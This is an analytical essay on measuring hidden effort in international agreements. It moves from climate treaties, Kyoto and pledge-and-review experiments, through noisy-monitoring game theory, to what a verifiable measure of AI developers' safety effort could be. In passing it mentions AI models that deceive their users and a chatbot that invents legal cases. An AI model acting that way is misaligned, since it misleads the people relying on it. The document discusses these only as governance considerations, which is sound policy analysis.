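Aldy and Pizer set four tests for a good measure of effort. It should capture everything a country does to cut emissions and leave out changes with other causes. Outsiders should be able to observe it and to recalculate it, and it should work for as many countries as possible. None of the emissions, price and cost measures they examine passes all four tests.

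Emission levels do well on every test except the first, which concerns effort. Dividing emissions by national income avoids penalising a country for growing, but it doesn't isolate effort either, because growing economies tend to become less carbon-intensive anyway. Between 1997 and 2012, carbon dioxide per unit of income fell by 2.5% a year in China and 2.6% a year in the United States, while China's fossil fuel emissions nearly tripled and American ones fell by 6%. Comparisons between countries in a single year also depend on the exchange rate. China emitted about five times as much per dollar as the United States at market rates, but only about 60% more after adjusting for local prices.

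A carbon price, such as a tax on each tonne, is what companies and households pay to emit one more tonne. It reveals how expensive a cut the government is willing to impose, but not how many tonnes are cut. If the cost of cutting rises steadily from zero up to the carbon price, then

total cost = ½ × carbon price × tonnes avoided

At $50 a tonne, a country that avoids 10 million tonnes bears a cost of about $250 million. A country with few cheap options avoids only 1 million tonnes at the same price, at a cost of $25 million.

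The nominal carbon price may also apply to only part of the economy. In 2009 Norway taxed the carbon in petrol at $58 a tonne and exempted coal. A government can also quietly cut other taxes for the companies that pay the carbon tax, and a carbon price doesn't reflect rules such as efficiency standards. Analysts can calculate an implied price for such policies by dividing their cost by the tonnes of emissions they avoid. For Germany's solar subsidies this came to more than €500 a tonne, when permits in the European carbon market sold for about €8. The high figure could reflect enormous effort or poor value for money, and the researchers who calculated it concluded that it reflected some of both.

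Energy prices show whether a government is offsetting its carbon tax with subsidies, because they include both. However, they also vary with local supplies of gas and coal, and many regulations cut emissions without changing prices much.

Abatement cost, meaning what a country loses by cutting its emissions, is the closest of these measures to what economists mean by effort. It is also the hardest to measure, because an analyst has to model an economy in which the policies never existed. Competent teams can make different assumptions and get different answers, and few models cover more than about ten countries. Industrialised countries alone have reported more than a thousand climate policies, far more than the models can represent. Some policies also have negative costs. A government that scraps fossil fuel subsidies may cut emissions and make its country richer, but still face opposition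 from drivers. Economists would record no sacrifice, although the politicians involved would probably consider that opposition one.

The measures that are easy to observe track effort poorly, and those that track it closely depend on a model, which is awkward for anyone drafting an agreement. Aldy and Pizer recommend using several measures together, as economists use output, unemployment and interest rates to judge an economy. They would have professional, independent reviewers do this, much as the International Monetary Fund regularly examines its members. *Comparing Emissions Mitigation Efforts Across Countries* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2017) makes a preliminary attempt for China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. The official reviews under the Paris Agreement do not attempt this, because their rules forbid reviewers from judging whether a target is adequate.

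Aldy and Pizer decline to decide how much effort is enough or which countries belong in the same group. That restriction is defensible because both decisions are judgments about fairness.

### Adaptation and finance

These measures all concern cutting emissions. The climate treaties also cover adaptation and finance, neither of which has an agreed unit like the tonne. Aldy and Pizer leave both out.

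Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that occurs, for example by building sea walls or planting crops that survive drought. Its purpose is to reduce harm to people, but there is no common unit for comparing a kilometre of sea wall with a hectare of hardier maize. At the Belém summit in November 2025, governments adopted several dozen voluntary indicators covering areas such as water, food and health. A government can use them to see whether it is better prepared than it was five years ago. They are much less useful for comparing countries, because there is no agreed way to weigh a clinic against a reservoir.

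Climate finance, the money that richer countries provide or raise to help poorer ones, is measured in dollars, but the total depends on what is counted. In 2009 the richer countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 without settling what would count towards it. Suppose a government lends $100 million at low interest for a railway. It can report the full $100 million. Counting only what the borrower saves compared with a commercial loan might reduce the figure to $30 million, and counting only half of that saving, because only half of the railway's purpose is to cut emissions, would reduce it to $15 million. Choices like these explain much of the gap between the totals published by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the far lower estimates of the charity Oxfam.

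### Canada leaves Kyoto

Tonnes are at least well defined, so Kyoto is a fair test of whether measuring something makes countries deliver it. Shishlov and colleagues found that all 36 countries that fully took part complied on paper. Only nine emitted more than they had promised, and they covered the excess with allowances or credits, as the rules permitted.

Canada is not among the 36. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but its own inventories showed emissions well above that target. In December 2011 the government announced that it was withdrawing from the Protocol, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period for meeting the target. Morel and Shishlov note that the Protocol allowed this. Countries that missed their targets had to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added, so Canada avoided that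 penalty by leaving.

Canada could have stayed in and complied without cutting any emissions at home. It could have bought surplus allowances, known as "hot air", which were plentiful in countries such as Estonia and Ukraine. Estonia sold 72.6 million of them for €388 million, a little over €5 a tonne. Canada's exit is therefore also a poor measure of its effort.

The compliance system was stricter about paperwork than about excess emissions. In 2016 reviewers raised two formal questions about Ukraine, which had submitted its final report late and had not handed in enough allowances to cover its emissions (UNFCCC, 2016). Ukraine had been given more than twice as many allowances as it needed, and it later handed in the missing ones. Canada received no penalty, although its emissions were over the limit.

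### A game of pledge and review

The Paris Agreement has no penalty like Kyoto's and relies on the hope that countries will do more if they are watched. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this idea in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, an experiment with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg.

The students played in groups of five for real money. Each received 5 black chips worth €0.10 and 15 red chips worth €1, standing for cheap and expensive ways to cut emissions. Every chip contributed paid all five players €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20, which stood for a climate catastrophe. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero if everybody contributed everything. The instructions did not mention the climate.

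Once the group has passed 50 chips, each further chip lowers the risk of losing €20 by 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player, and also pays each player €0.05. Players are tempted to free-ride because a player who gives up a red chip loses €1 and gets back only €0.45, although the group as a whole gets back €2.25. Each player would go home with €24 if all five contributed everything and €14.50 if all five kept everything.

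Each group first chose a collective target, then its members pledged individual amounts and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone saw every figure. Some groups also had a review, in which the players graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The review took place after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's winnings. The group averages, out of 100 chips, come from the slides of a lecture, Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*.

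| | Target | Pledges | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| Review after pledges | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 |
| Review between rounds | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 |
| Review at the end | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 |

Players pledged less than the target and contributed less than they pledged, with or without a review. Reviews raised pledges more than contributions, so the gap grew from about 17 chips to between 20 and 26. The review at the end did best, with contributions 19% higher than without a review and the risk of catastrophe down from 84% to 62%. But even that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and with only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

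When the students graded one another between rounds, the grades depended on the chips already contributed, not on pledges. At the end, higher pledges went with worse grades, because players who had promised a lot often had not delivered. On average, the students gave themselves better grades than the others gave them.

Results varied much more between groups than between versions of the game. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free-rider as anyone who contributed five chips or fewer in the first round. The eleven groups that ended with at least 75 chips had only one free-rider in total, while the six groups that ended with 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 each. Everyone could see who the free-riders were, and players who had been willing to cooperate mainly responded by contributing less in the second round. Measurement made the free-riding visible but did not prevent it, and in these groups seeing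 it seems to have made cooperation worse.

The game in Magdeburg was played once by five students for a few euros, whereas the climate regime involves 190 governments that meet every year and trade with one another. Governments also have voters and reputations to think of, which could make a review more effective than it was in the game. In other respects the game was easier than real climate cooperation. Its five players knew exactly what the others had done, and giving up a chip was the same thing as effort. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries may care about one another's effort, which is only "imperfectly correlated" with emissions.

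Barrett and Dannenberg would keep the reviews, which did no harm to cooperation in their experiment, but add something that gives free-riders more to lose. Cooperating countries cannot shut others out of a stable climate, but they can control access to their markets. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Barrett and Dannenberg cite, proposes tariffs on countries that stay outside the group.

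## Why does effort that others cannot see invite free-riding?

Penalties such as tariffs deter only the free-riding that somebody notices. Some of the students in Magdeburg free-rode even though they could count one another's chips. Much of an AI developer's safety effort takes place inside the company, where rivals and governments see little of it. We can use a simple game to work out how unreliable their information can be before cooperation becomes impossible.

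### Two developers

Suppose that in each round two AI developers, A and B, choose whether to work on safety or to shirk. Working lowers a developer's own payoff by 3, but it also reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which adds 2 to each developer's payoff. If both work, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A shirks | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

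Whatever B does, A gains 1 by shirking, and the same holds for B. If they play only once, both shirk and get nothing, although each would have gotten 1 if neither had shirked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that the real players are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task) is in nobody's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. In the case for racing that it rejects, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the two-developer game, the paper's argument means that the protection a developer gets from its own effort is worth more to it than what it gives up. A company that got 4 instead of 2 from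 its own effort would make that effort even if nobody were watching.

They do allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, so the other side's behavior would still matter. If shirking alone brought only 0.5 instead of 2, each developer would be willing to work, but only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to work. Monitoring would then have to show each developer that the other was working, which is easier than deterring shirking. The calculations below keep the original numbers, which describe the harder case.

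If the developers meet round after round, each can make its own effort depend on what the other did before. How much this helps depends on the discount factor, d, which is how much a payoff of 1 next round is worth to a developer now. Suppose each developer sees exactly what the other did, and both stop working for good after any breach. Working forever is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), while shirking brings 2 once and nothing afterwards. Working is at least as good if 1/(1 − d) ≥ 2, so d must be at least 1/2.

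### Adding noise

Now suppose that neither developer sees the other's effort. Each sees only a public signal. A bad signal might be a leaked complaint about skipped tests or a model that misbehaves after release. It appears with probability p if both developers work and with a higher probability q if one of them shirks. It does not show who shirked, or whether anyone did. If p and q were equal, the signal would carry no information about effort, so neither developer could respond to the other's shirking, and both would shirk in every round however patient they were.

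Suppose that the developers keep their old rule and stop working for good after the first bad signal. Call the value of cooperation V. If both work, each gets 1 now, and with probability 1 − p cooperation survives into the next round:

V = 1 + d(1 − p)V

A developer that shirks once gets 2 now, but cooperation survives only with probability 1 − q. Working is therefore worthwhile if

V ≥ 2 + d(1 − q)V

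The first equation gives V = 1/(1 − d(1 − p)). Putting this into the second and rearranging leaves

d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p)

With perfect observation, p = 0 and q = 1, and the minimum discount factor is 1/2, as before. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, it rises to about 0.77. If q is no more than 2p, the minimum is 1 or greater, so no amount of patience is enough.

The difference between 0.5 and 0.77 could easily matter. A developer that discounts next year's profits by 10% and thinks there is a 30% chance each year that the race will end for good, leaving nothing to cooperate about, has a discount factor of 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. Because 0.64 lies between the two figures, the developer would keep an agreement under which everybody's effort was visible but break one that relied on the noisy signal, even though the developer and its payoffs are the same in both cases.

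### False alarms

Stopping for good after a bad signal is also wasteful. A false alarm, in which the signal is bad although both developers worked, comes after ten rounds on average, and neither developer gets anything from then on. The loss is greater for patient developers because they care more about those later rounds. Expressed as a constant payoff per round, cooperation is worth 0.75 to each developer at d = 0.77, 0.34 at d = 0.95 and 0.09 at d = 0.99.

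A milder punishment avoids most of this loss. Shirking gains a developer 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by q − p, which here is 0.4. So a bad signal has to cost each developer at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 to deter it. Honest developers also pay this price, because they get a bad signal one time in ten. That costs them 0.25 a round on average and leaves 0.75 of the 1 they would have with perfect observation. In general,

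best average payoff = 1 − p/(q − p)

The reasoning comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). At d = 0.95, the developers can come close to the limit by suspending their effort for four rounds after each bad signal and then starting again, which gives each of them a payoff of 0.74. Three rounds would not be enough to deter shirking.

The table applies both formulas to signals of different quality.

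| Bad signal if both work (p) | Bad signal if one shirks (q) | Discount factor needed | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | impossible | 0 |

False alarms do more damage than missed breaches. Reasonably patient partners can sustain full cooperation with a monitor that misses half of all breaches but never flags an honest developer, but none with a monitor that catches every breach and flags honest developers half the time. In this game, choosing the more sensitive measure for an agreement would often be a mistake.

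More frequent reporting can also do harm. Pearce and colleagues found that reporting sooner has the same effect as lowering the interest rate under perfect observation, but not when signals are noisy. Suppose the developers see their signals only after every second round, both at once, and punish only if both are bad. Two honest developers get two bad signals with probability 0.01. One act of shirking raises this to 0.05, so the punishment must take away 25 in payoff to deter it. Honest developers then lose 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 every two rounds instead of every round, and the best average payoff rises to about 0.87. The signals must be released together, because a developer that had already seen a good one from the first round could shirk in the second without any risk. However, a punishment of 25 is a credible threat only if cooperation is worth that much, which requires a discount factor of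 about 0.97.

### Knowing who shirked

The loss from false alarms depends on the signal not showing who committed a breach, so that both developers have to be punished for something only one could have done. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which very patient players can do as well as if they saw everything, even though the signals stay noisy. The main condition is that a breach by one player must produce a different pattern of signals from a breach by another.

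Suppose each developer has its own signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if it works and 0.5 if it shirks, and a developer with a bad signal pays the other a fine of 2.5. Shirking then raises a developer's expected fines by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which equals the gain from shirking. If both work, each still pays 0.25 a round on average because of false alarms, but it receives the same amount from the other, so both keep the full 1. The fines only move money between the developers, whereas suspending effort destroys something both wanted.

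The Montreal Protocol ran into the same problem over CFC-11, because the scientists who first noticed the new emissions could not tell which country they came from. AI incidents are easier to attribute than a gas that mixes in the air, since the developer of the system involved is usually known. But if fines are paid to rivals, each developer would profit from bad signals about the other. Such fines are safe only if neither developer can influence the evidence, as verification requires.

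### Rewarding the part that can be measured

In the game, a developer either works or shirks, but real effort has many parts, and some are easier to observe than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of what it wants from a worker. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach what was on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

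In their model, a worker divides her attention among several tasks, and what she minds is the total. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a rate, a, for each unit of measured performance. The measurement contains random error with variance σ², so a higher rate makes her income riskier, and she has to be compensated for that. With a single measure, what the employer and the worker have to share between them is

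surplus = benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × r × a² × σ²

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Doubling the rate quadruples the last term. It is a price paid for noise, like the 0.25 a round in the game.

Rewarding a worker for one task draws attention away from the others, so measuring that task precisely does not solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive should be on the easily measured one. A fixed wage may be the best contract even if the employer can measure part of the job well and the worker would respond strongly to incentives for it. This would explain why employers use bonuses much less than simpler theories predict.

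Suppose a developer has 10 safety staff. Some run standard tests, which outsiders can count, and the others look for unknown dangers, which outsiders can't measure. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so let the total reduction in risk be the sum of the square roots of the two staff numbers. An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. If an agreement rewards the developer for the number of people running tests, and it moves to nine testers and one person looking for unknown dangers, the total is √9 + √1 = 4.0. The number of testers has risen by 80%, but the risk reduction has fallen by about a tenth.

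The reward need not be large to cause this. Even a developer that cared about risk reduction for its own sake would choose the nine-and-one split if each person on the tests earned it a reward worth a third of a unit of risk reduction. Hiring more staff would not necessarily make up for the loss. A developer with eight staff, split four and four, also achieves a risk reduction of 4.0. If the agreement induced that developer to hire two more people and put nine of its ten staff on the tests, its score would more than double, but its risk reduction would stay at 4.0.

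Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer who cannot measure a task can still encourage it by taking away the rewards from whatever competes with it. They predict that a firm will be strictest about personal business in office hours with staff whose performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission needs few such rules, since private errands cost her income, but an official on a fixed wage needs more. Similarly, an AI agreement could leave safety work unmeasured and limit the activities that compete with it for people and compute. In the two-developer game, working costs 3 partly because the same staff could have been building a product. If a limit on new products brought that cost below 2, each developer would work for its own protection, and nobody would need to observe its effort.

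The analogy is weak in one respect, because an employer can forbid things, whereas the parties to a treaty have to agree to be restricted. Compliance with the limit would still need checking, but a ban on something large may be easier to observe than the care each party takes.

They also suggest separating the tasks. If one person does all the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest, the first can have strong incentives and the second a fixed wage, so neither neglects one task for the other. A safety department could be divided similarly, with its open-ended research on a protected budget that does not depend on any score. Management would still set the size of that budget, so outsiders would also have to watch how the company divides its spending between this research and the measurable work.

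### Punishment under noise in the laboratory

The game assumes players calculate the right punishment and stick to it. People in experiments do neither, and noise seems to affect them more than it would affect players who did.

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, had 339 students in Sydney play in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and either kept them all or contributed them all, which gave each of the three players 10 points. Each player earned 30 points if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did. In half of the groups, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a non-contributor. Non-contributors always appeared as non-contributors, so the only errors were false alarms. Even so, when all three players contributed, at least one would appear not to have in 27% of rounds.

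Some groups could not punish. In others, a player could pay 1 point to take 3 from somebody else, up to that player's earnings from the round. In the remaining groups, 1 point took away 6 and there was no such limit. Ambrus and Greiner report these averages per round:

| | Contribution (of 20) | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, no punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 |
| Accurate records, regular punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 |
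| Accurate records, strong punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Noisy records, no punishment | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Noisy records, regular punishment | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Noisy records, strong punishment | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, people contributed and earned more as punishment became more severe. With noisy records, regular punishment still raised contributions, but the players punished so often that they ended up with 19.1 points, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment. The evidence that regular punishment lowered earnings is moderate, because a simple comparison of the noisy groups with and without it found no significant difference, while a regression using all the data did.

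The players' reactions help explain the result. Non-contributors who were punished tended to contribute in the next round. But contributors who were punished became less likely to contribute again, and more contributors were punished when records were noisy. Some groups with accurate records cooperated fully from start to finish without punishing anyone, but no group did so under noise and regular punishment.

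*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) varied how accurately players saw one another's contributions. In Bonn, 192 people played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player could contribute 0 to 20 units, and each unit paid 0.4 to everyone in the group. Players saw the others' contributions correctly every time, 90% of the time or half of the time, and otherwise saw a random number. Each observer got a separate signal, so one player might see a contribution as 10 while another saw it as 3.

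Players punished more often as the evidence got worse. They punished on 13% of occasions when signals were accurate, 18% when signals were 90% accurate, and 25% when signals were right only half of the time. Each punishment was a little milder, but total punishment rose by about two-thirds. The researchers had expected people to punish less, in keeping with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

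When signals were half accurate, players earned 31.2 units a round if they could punish each other and 35.3 if they could not. With accurate signals and punishment, they earned 36.7. Being punished had a similar effect whether the signals were good or bad. Each point of punishment raised a below-average contributor's next contribution by about 0.7 units and lowered other players' by about 0.5. Noisy signals reduced earnings mainly because more of the punishment went to the wrong people.

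Grechenig and colleagues conclude that middling sanctions are unlikely to be the best choice, and that a community should impose the full penalty when its information is good enough and no penalty otherwise. The U-shape that Ambrus and Greiner found fits this conclusion well. Grechenig and colleagues also think it could explain why treaties on issues such as pollution often require members to provide information but contain weak sanctions or none. That describes the Paris Agreement rather well, although governments have other reasons to avoid penalties, including the risk of having to pay them.

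Who decides on the punishment also matters. In a later experiment, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let groups decide by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals decided on their own whom to punish, with or without noise. This seems to be mainly because voting kept players from punishing those who had contributed. The result gives some support for leaving the decision to a committee. The Paris Agreement has a committee for missing reports but not for missed targets.

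The students played anonymously for small sums. Governments and companies have lawyers, hear the other side and can demand more evidence before they react, but they may also be slower to forgive. In these experiments and in Magdeburg, much of the damage came from cooperators who stopped cooperating. A developer accused of cheating after a careful year would probably be less careful the next year.

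### Effort that a treaty cannot specify

In the cases so far, hidden effort has only weakened cooperation, but *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) describes a case in which leaving some effort out of a treaty may make more countries join it. In the paper's model, countries emit greenhouse gases and invest in green technology over many periods. If a treaty could specify both emissions and investment, its members would invest the right amount, but most countries would prefer to stay outside and free-ride.

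Suppose a treaty can fix emissions but cannot specify investments. A country that has built wind farms can then cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to cut more at the next negotiation. Countries expect this, so they invest too little. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A long agreement avoids it by delaying the next negotiation, and in the model only a large coalition is willing to commit to one.

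This gives a member more to lose by leaving. Suppose a member saves 3 by leaving. If the others carry on almost as before, it loses only 1 in protection and is better off outside. But if its departure shrinks the coalition so much that the others sign only a short agreement and invest little, it loses, say, 4, and is better off staying. Battaglini and Harstad find that under certain conditions the countries can even reach the best possible outcome. Their working paper was not peer reviewed, but the journal version, *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), keeps this claim.

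The result does not show that hidden effort is harmless, because an investment can be visible and still be too hard to define in a treaty. The model also depends on a treaty that can fix emissions for a long time. Safety research resembles the investments because it would be hard to specify how much of it, or what kind, a developer owes. A long agreement on AI would still need a countable quantity in place of emissions, since a large coalition would otherwise have nothing to commit to.

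It also depends on governments behaving as far-sighted negotiators. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) studies politicians who negotiate with the next election in mind. They tend to sign treaties that promise too much and might not be carried out in full, and they are tempted to rely on technology instead of sanctions to make their promises believable. Battaglini and Harstad describe their evidence for this as preliminary, but Canada's departure from Kyoto is at least a reminder that a government may not feel bound by its predecessor's signature.

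### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. In this model, the danger increases as the teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

A version with two teams can be solved by hand. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each team's level of care, also between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. The team with the higher value of capability minus care wins. Winning safely is worth 1, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0.

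If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.1, it chooses a care level of 0.1, because with any more care, a completely reckless rival would overtake it. The winning AI is then 90% likely to cause a catastrophe. The average lead between two such teams is 1/3, so the average risk is 67%.

If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a care of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. Each team then has an even chance of winning. If one team lowered its care by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise to about 51%, but the chance that its AI was safe would fall to 49%, so it would gain nothing. Ignorance protects them because neither team can find out that the race is close, which is when both would abandon caution.

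Hostility makes both cases worse. If the teams were less hostile and valued a safe AI in the rival's hands at 0.5 instead of 0, a leader with a small lead would be twice as careful, because the rival would have less reason to take reckless risks to overtake it.

The teams in this model race once, with no agreement and no later round in which to respond to what the others did, so information can only intensify the competition. In the repeated game, information about effort makes cooperation possible. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. Developers have a reason to be careful if they see that their rivals are, but a reason to hurry if they see a rival just behind them. But in practice the same evidence can reveal both how careful a developer is and how close its rivals are. A test that showed whether a new AI model was safe to release would usually also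 show how capable it was, and a count of the chips used to train it would let competitors work out how far behind they were.

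## What would be the counterpart of a tonne of carbon dioxide for AI risk?

Five properties make the tonne of carbon dioxide useful in an agreement. It is physical, so it leaves traces whether or not anyone records it. It adds up, because ten countries emitting a tonne each warm the planet as much as one country emitting ten. It means the same thing in every country. Outsiders can estimate emissions from fuel trade and, increasingly, from the air. It also tracks the harm, since each extra tonne causes about the same extra warming.

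An AI agreement could do without some of these properties. Its measure can be abstract as long as outsiders can estimate it. Income is hardly physical, yet tax offices check it reasonably well because they can use records from banks and employers, which the taxpayer does not control. The measure must also mean the same thing for every developer, or nobody can tell which one is doing less. It must track the harm at least loosely, because developers will work towards whatever the agreement counts. Whether it has to add up depends on the nature of the risk, which differs between AI and the climate.

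### Why safety effort does not add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. If x<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of party i and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, then

summed: X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>

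weakest link: X = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

best shot: X = max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

Limiting warming follows the summed rule. The weakest-link rule applies on a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own coast, because the sea comes in at the lowest point of the wall. It also applied to smallpox, because no country could safely stop vaccinating while the virus still circulated in another.

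Free-riding is less tempting on the island than in cutting emissions. Suppose raising a stretch of wall costs each owner $1,000, and dry land is worth $3,000 to each. If all his neighbours have built, an owner who saves $1,000 by not building loses the $3,000 value of dry land, so he builds too. If even one neighbour has not built, money spent on his own wall is wasted. An owner who values dry land at only $500 will not build, and everyone's land floods. An AI developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or expects to gain enormously by being first, is like this owner.

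Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%. If one developer stops testing its models and its chance rises to 20%, the combined chance rises to 23.2%. Even if the other four then reduced their chances to zero, the combined chance would still be 20%. By contrast, if five countries each emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one increased its emissions to 150 million, the other four could cancel the increase by cutting 12.5 million tonnes each.

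Small probabilities can be added with little error (five times 1% is almost exactly the 4.9% above), but the effort that lowers them can't. Suppose each unit of safety effort cuts a developer's risk tenfold: one unit leaves a risk of 10%, two leave 1% and three leave 0.1%. Two developers with two units each have a combined risk of 2.0%. If one has three units and the other has one, the total effort is the same, but the combined risk is 10.1%. A market in which a careless developer could buy surplus effort from a careful one would therefore be a mistake, though the equivalent trade in carbon is harmless. Christoph's permits would trade compute instead of care, which avoids the worst of this problem, but the same amount of compute is still more dangerous when a careless developer uses it.

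AI risk is not a pure weakest-link problem either. If all five developers are about equally careful, an improvement by any one of them helps as much as the same improvement by another. Safety research is closer to the best-shot rule. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users and publishes it, the others can benefit by using it, without having to discover it themselves.

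An agreement on precautions would therefore need a minimum for each developer more than a shared total. This makes compliance easier to measure in one way, since the measure only has to show whether each developer meets the minimum. It also makes gaps in membership more serious. A climate agreement that covers 80% of emissions deals with roughly 80% of the problem, while an AI agreement that covers four developers out of five might leave out most of the risk.

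### Seven candidates

The table shows how seven possible measures for AI score on the five properties, with the tonne for comparison. The scores are rough judgments, and several are debatable.

| | Physical | Adds up | Same meaning everywhere | Outsiders can estimate it | Tracks the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of carbon dioxide | yes | yes | yes | largely | yes |
| Spending and staff | partly | yes | partly | partly | weakly |
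| Compute allocation | yes | yes | partly | hardly | weakly |
| Training compute | yes | partly | largely | partly | weakly |
| Evaluation results | no | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Incidents | partly | yes | no | partly | too late |
| Adherence to procedures | no | no | no | with access | partly |
| Estimated probability of catastrophe | no | roughly | in principle | hardly | yes, if the estimate is right |

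Spending, staff and compute are the easiest to count, but they measure danger poorly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of the recent treaty proposals use training compute as a first filter, partly because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase from earlier work. Evaluation results are more closely tied to harm, but they cannot establish that a model is safe. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, estimating the risk itself would be more direct still but is harder to do reliably.

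### Incidents

Counting catastrophes is useless for checking compliance, but an agreement could count smaller events, such as a criminal's successful use of a model in a break-in or a near miss that the developer's staff caught. *Risk thresholds* recommends collecting such data because there is so little of it that estimates of AI risk must rely mostly on modelling and expert judgment.

Using incident reports to score developers, rather than to learn from the incidents, can reward developers who notice fewer of them. Suppose that developer A has 40 incidents in a year and notices 80% of them, while developer B has 100 and notices 20%. If both report every incident they notice, A reports 32 and B reports 20, so B looks safer. The easiest way for A to improve its score would be to look less hard for incidents. A penalty for each incident would strengthen that temptation and also tempt developers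 to argue that an event was not really an incident. A common definition could settle some of these arguments, but it would not make developers search for incidents.

Timing is a problem even when the reports are complete. Incidents with a new model mostly come to light after its release, so a good record describes a company's past models, and the next one may be able to do things that none of them could.

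It is also unclear how minor incidents relate to major ones. If one minor incident in a thousand turned into a catastrophe, 20 incidents a year would imply a yearly risk of about 2%. Nobody knows that ratio for AI, and it probably differs widely between kinds of incident. If a chatbot invented legal cases thousands of times, we would learn nothing about whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

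A single serious incident can be more informative than the number of incidents, because it can reveal a specific flaw that other developers then look for in their own systems. But companies will describe their mistakes candidly only if doing so does not count heavily against them, which is a reason to keep incident reports out of the compliance score.

### Adherence to procedures

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, documents that name the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. An agreement could measure whether developers follow these frameworks. An auditor with access to the records can check fairly easily whether a test took place before a release, and can do so before any harm occurs.

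Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, treats safety frameworks as measuring instruments and asks how good they are. Her main example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten. Under that version, the company inferred the risk of catastrophe, which can't be observed, from test results, the conditions in which a model would run, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. It expressed the result as an AI Safety Level. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time, level 3 covered models with certain dangerous capabilities, and the company had yet to work out the details of level 4. The company was to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in compute.

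Such levels are ranks, like the grades in the Magdeburg game. Two models at level 2 do not make one at level 4, and the step from 2 to 3 need not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4, so adding or averaging the levels gives no meaningful result.

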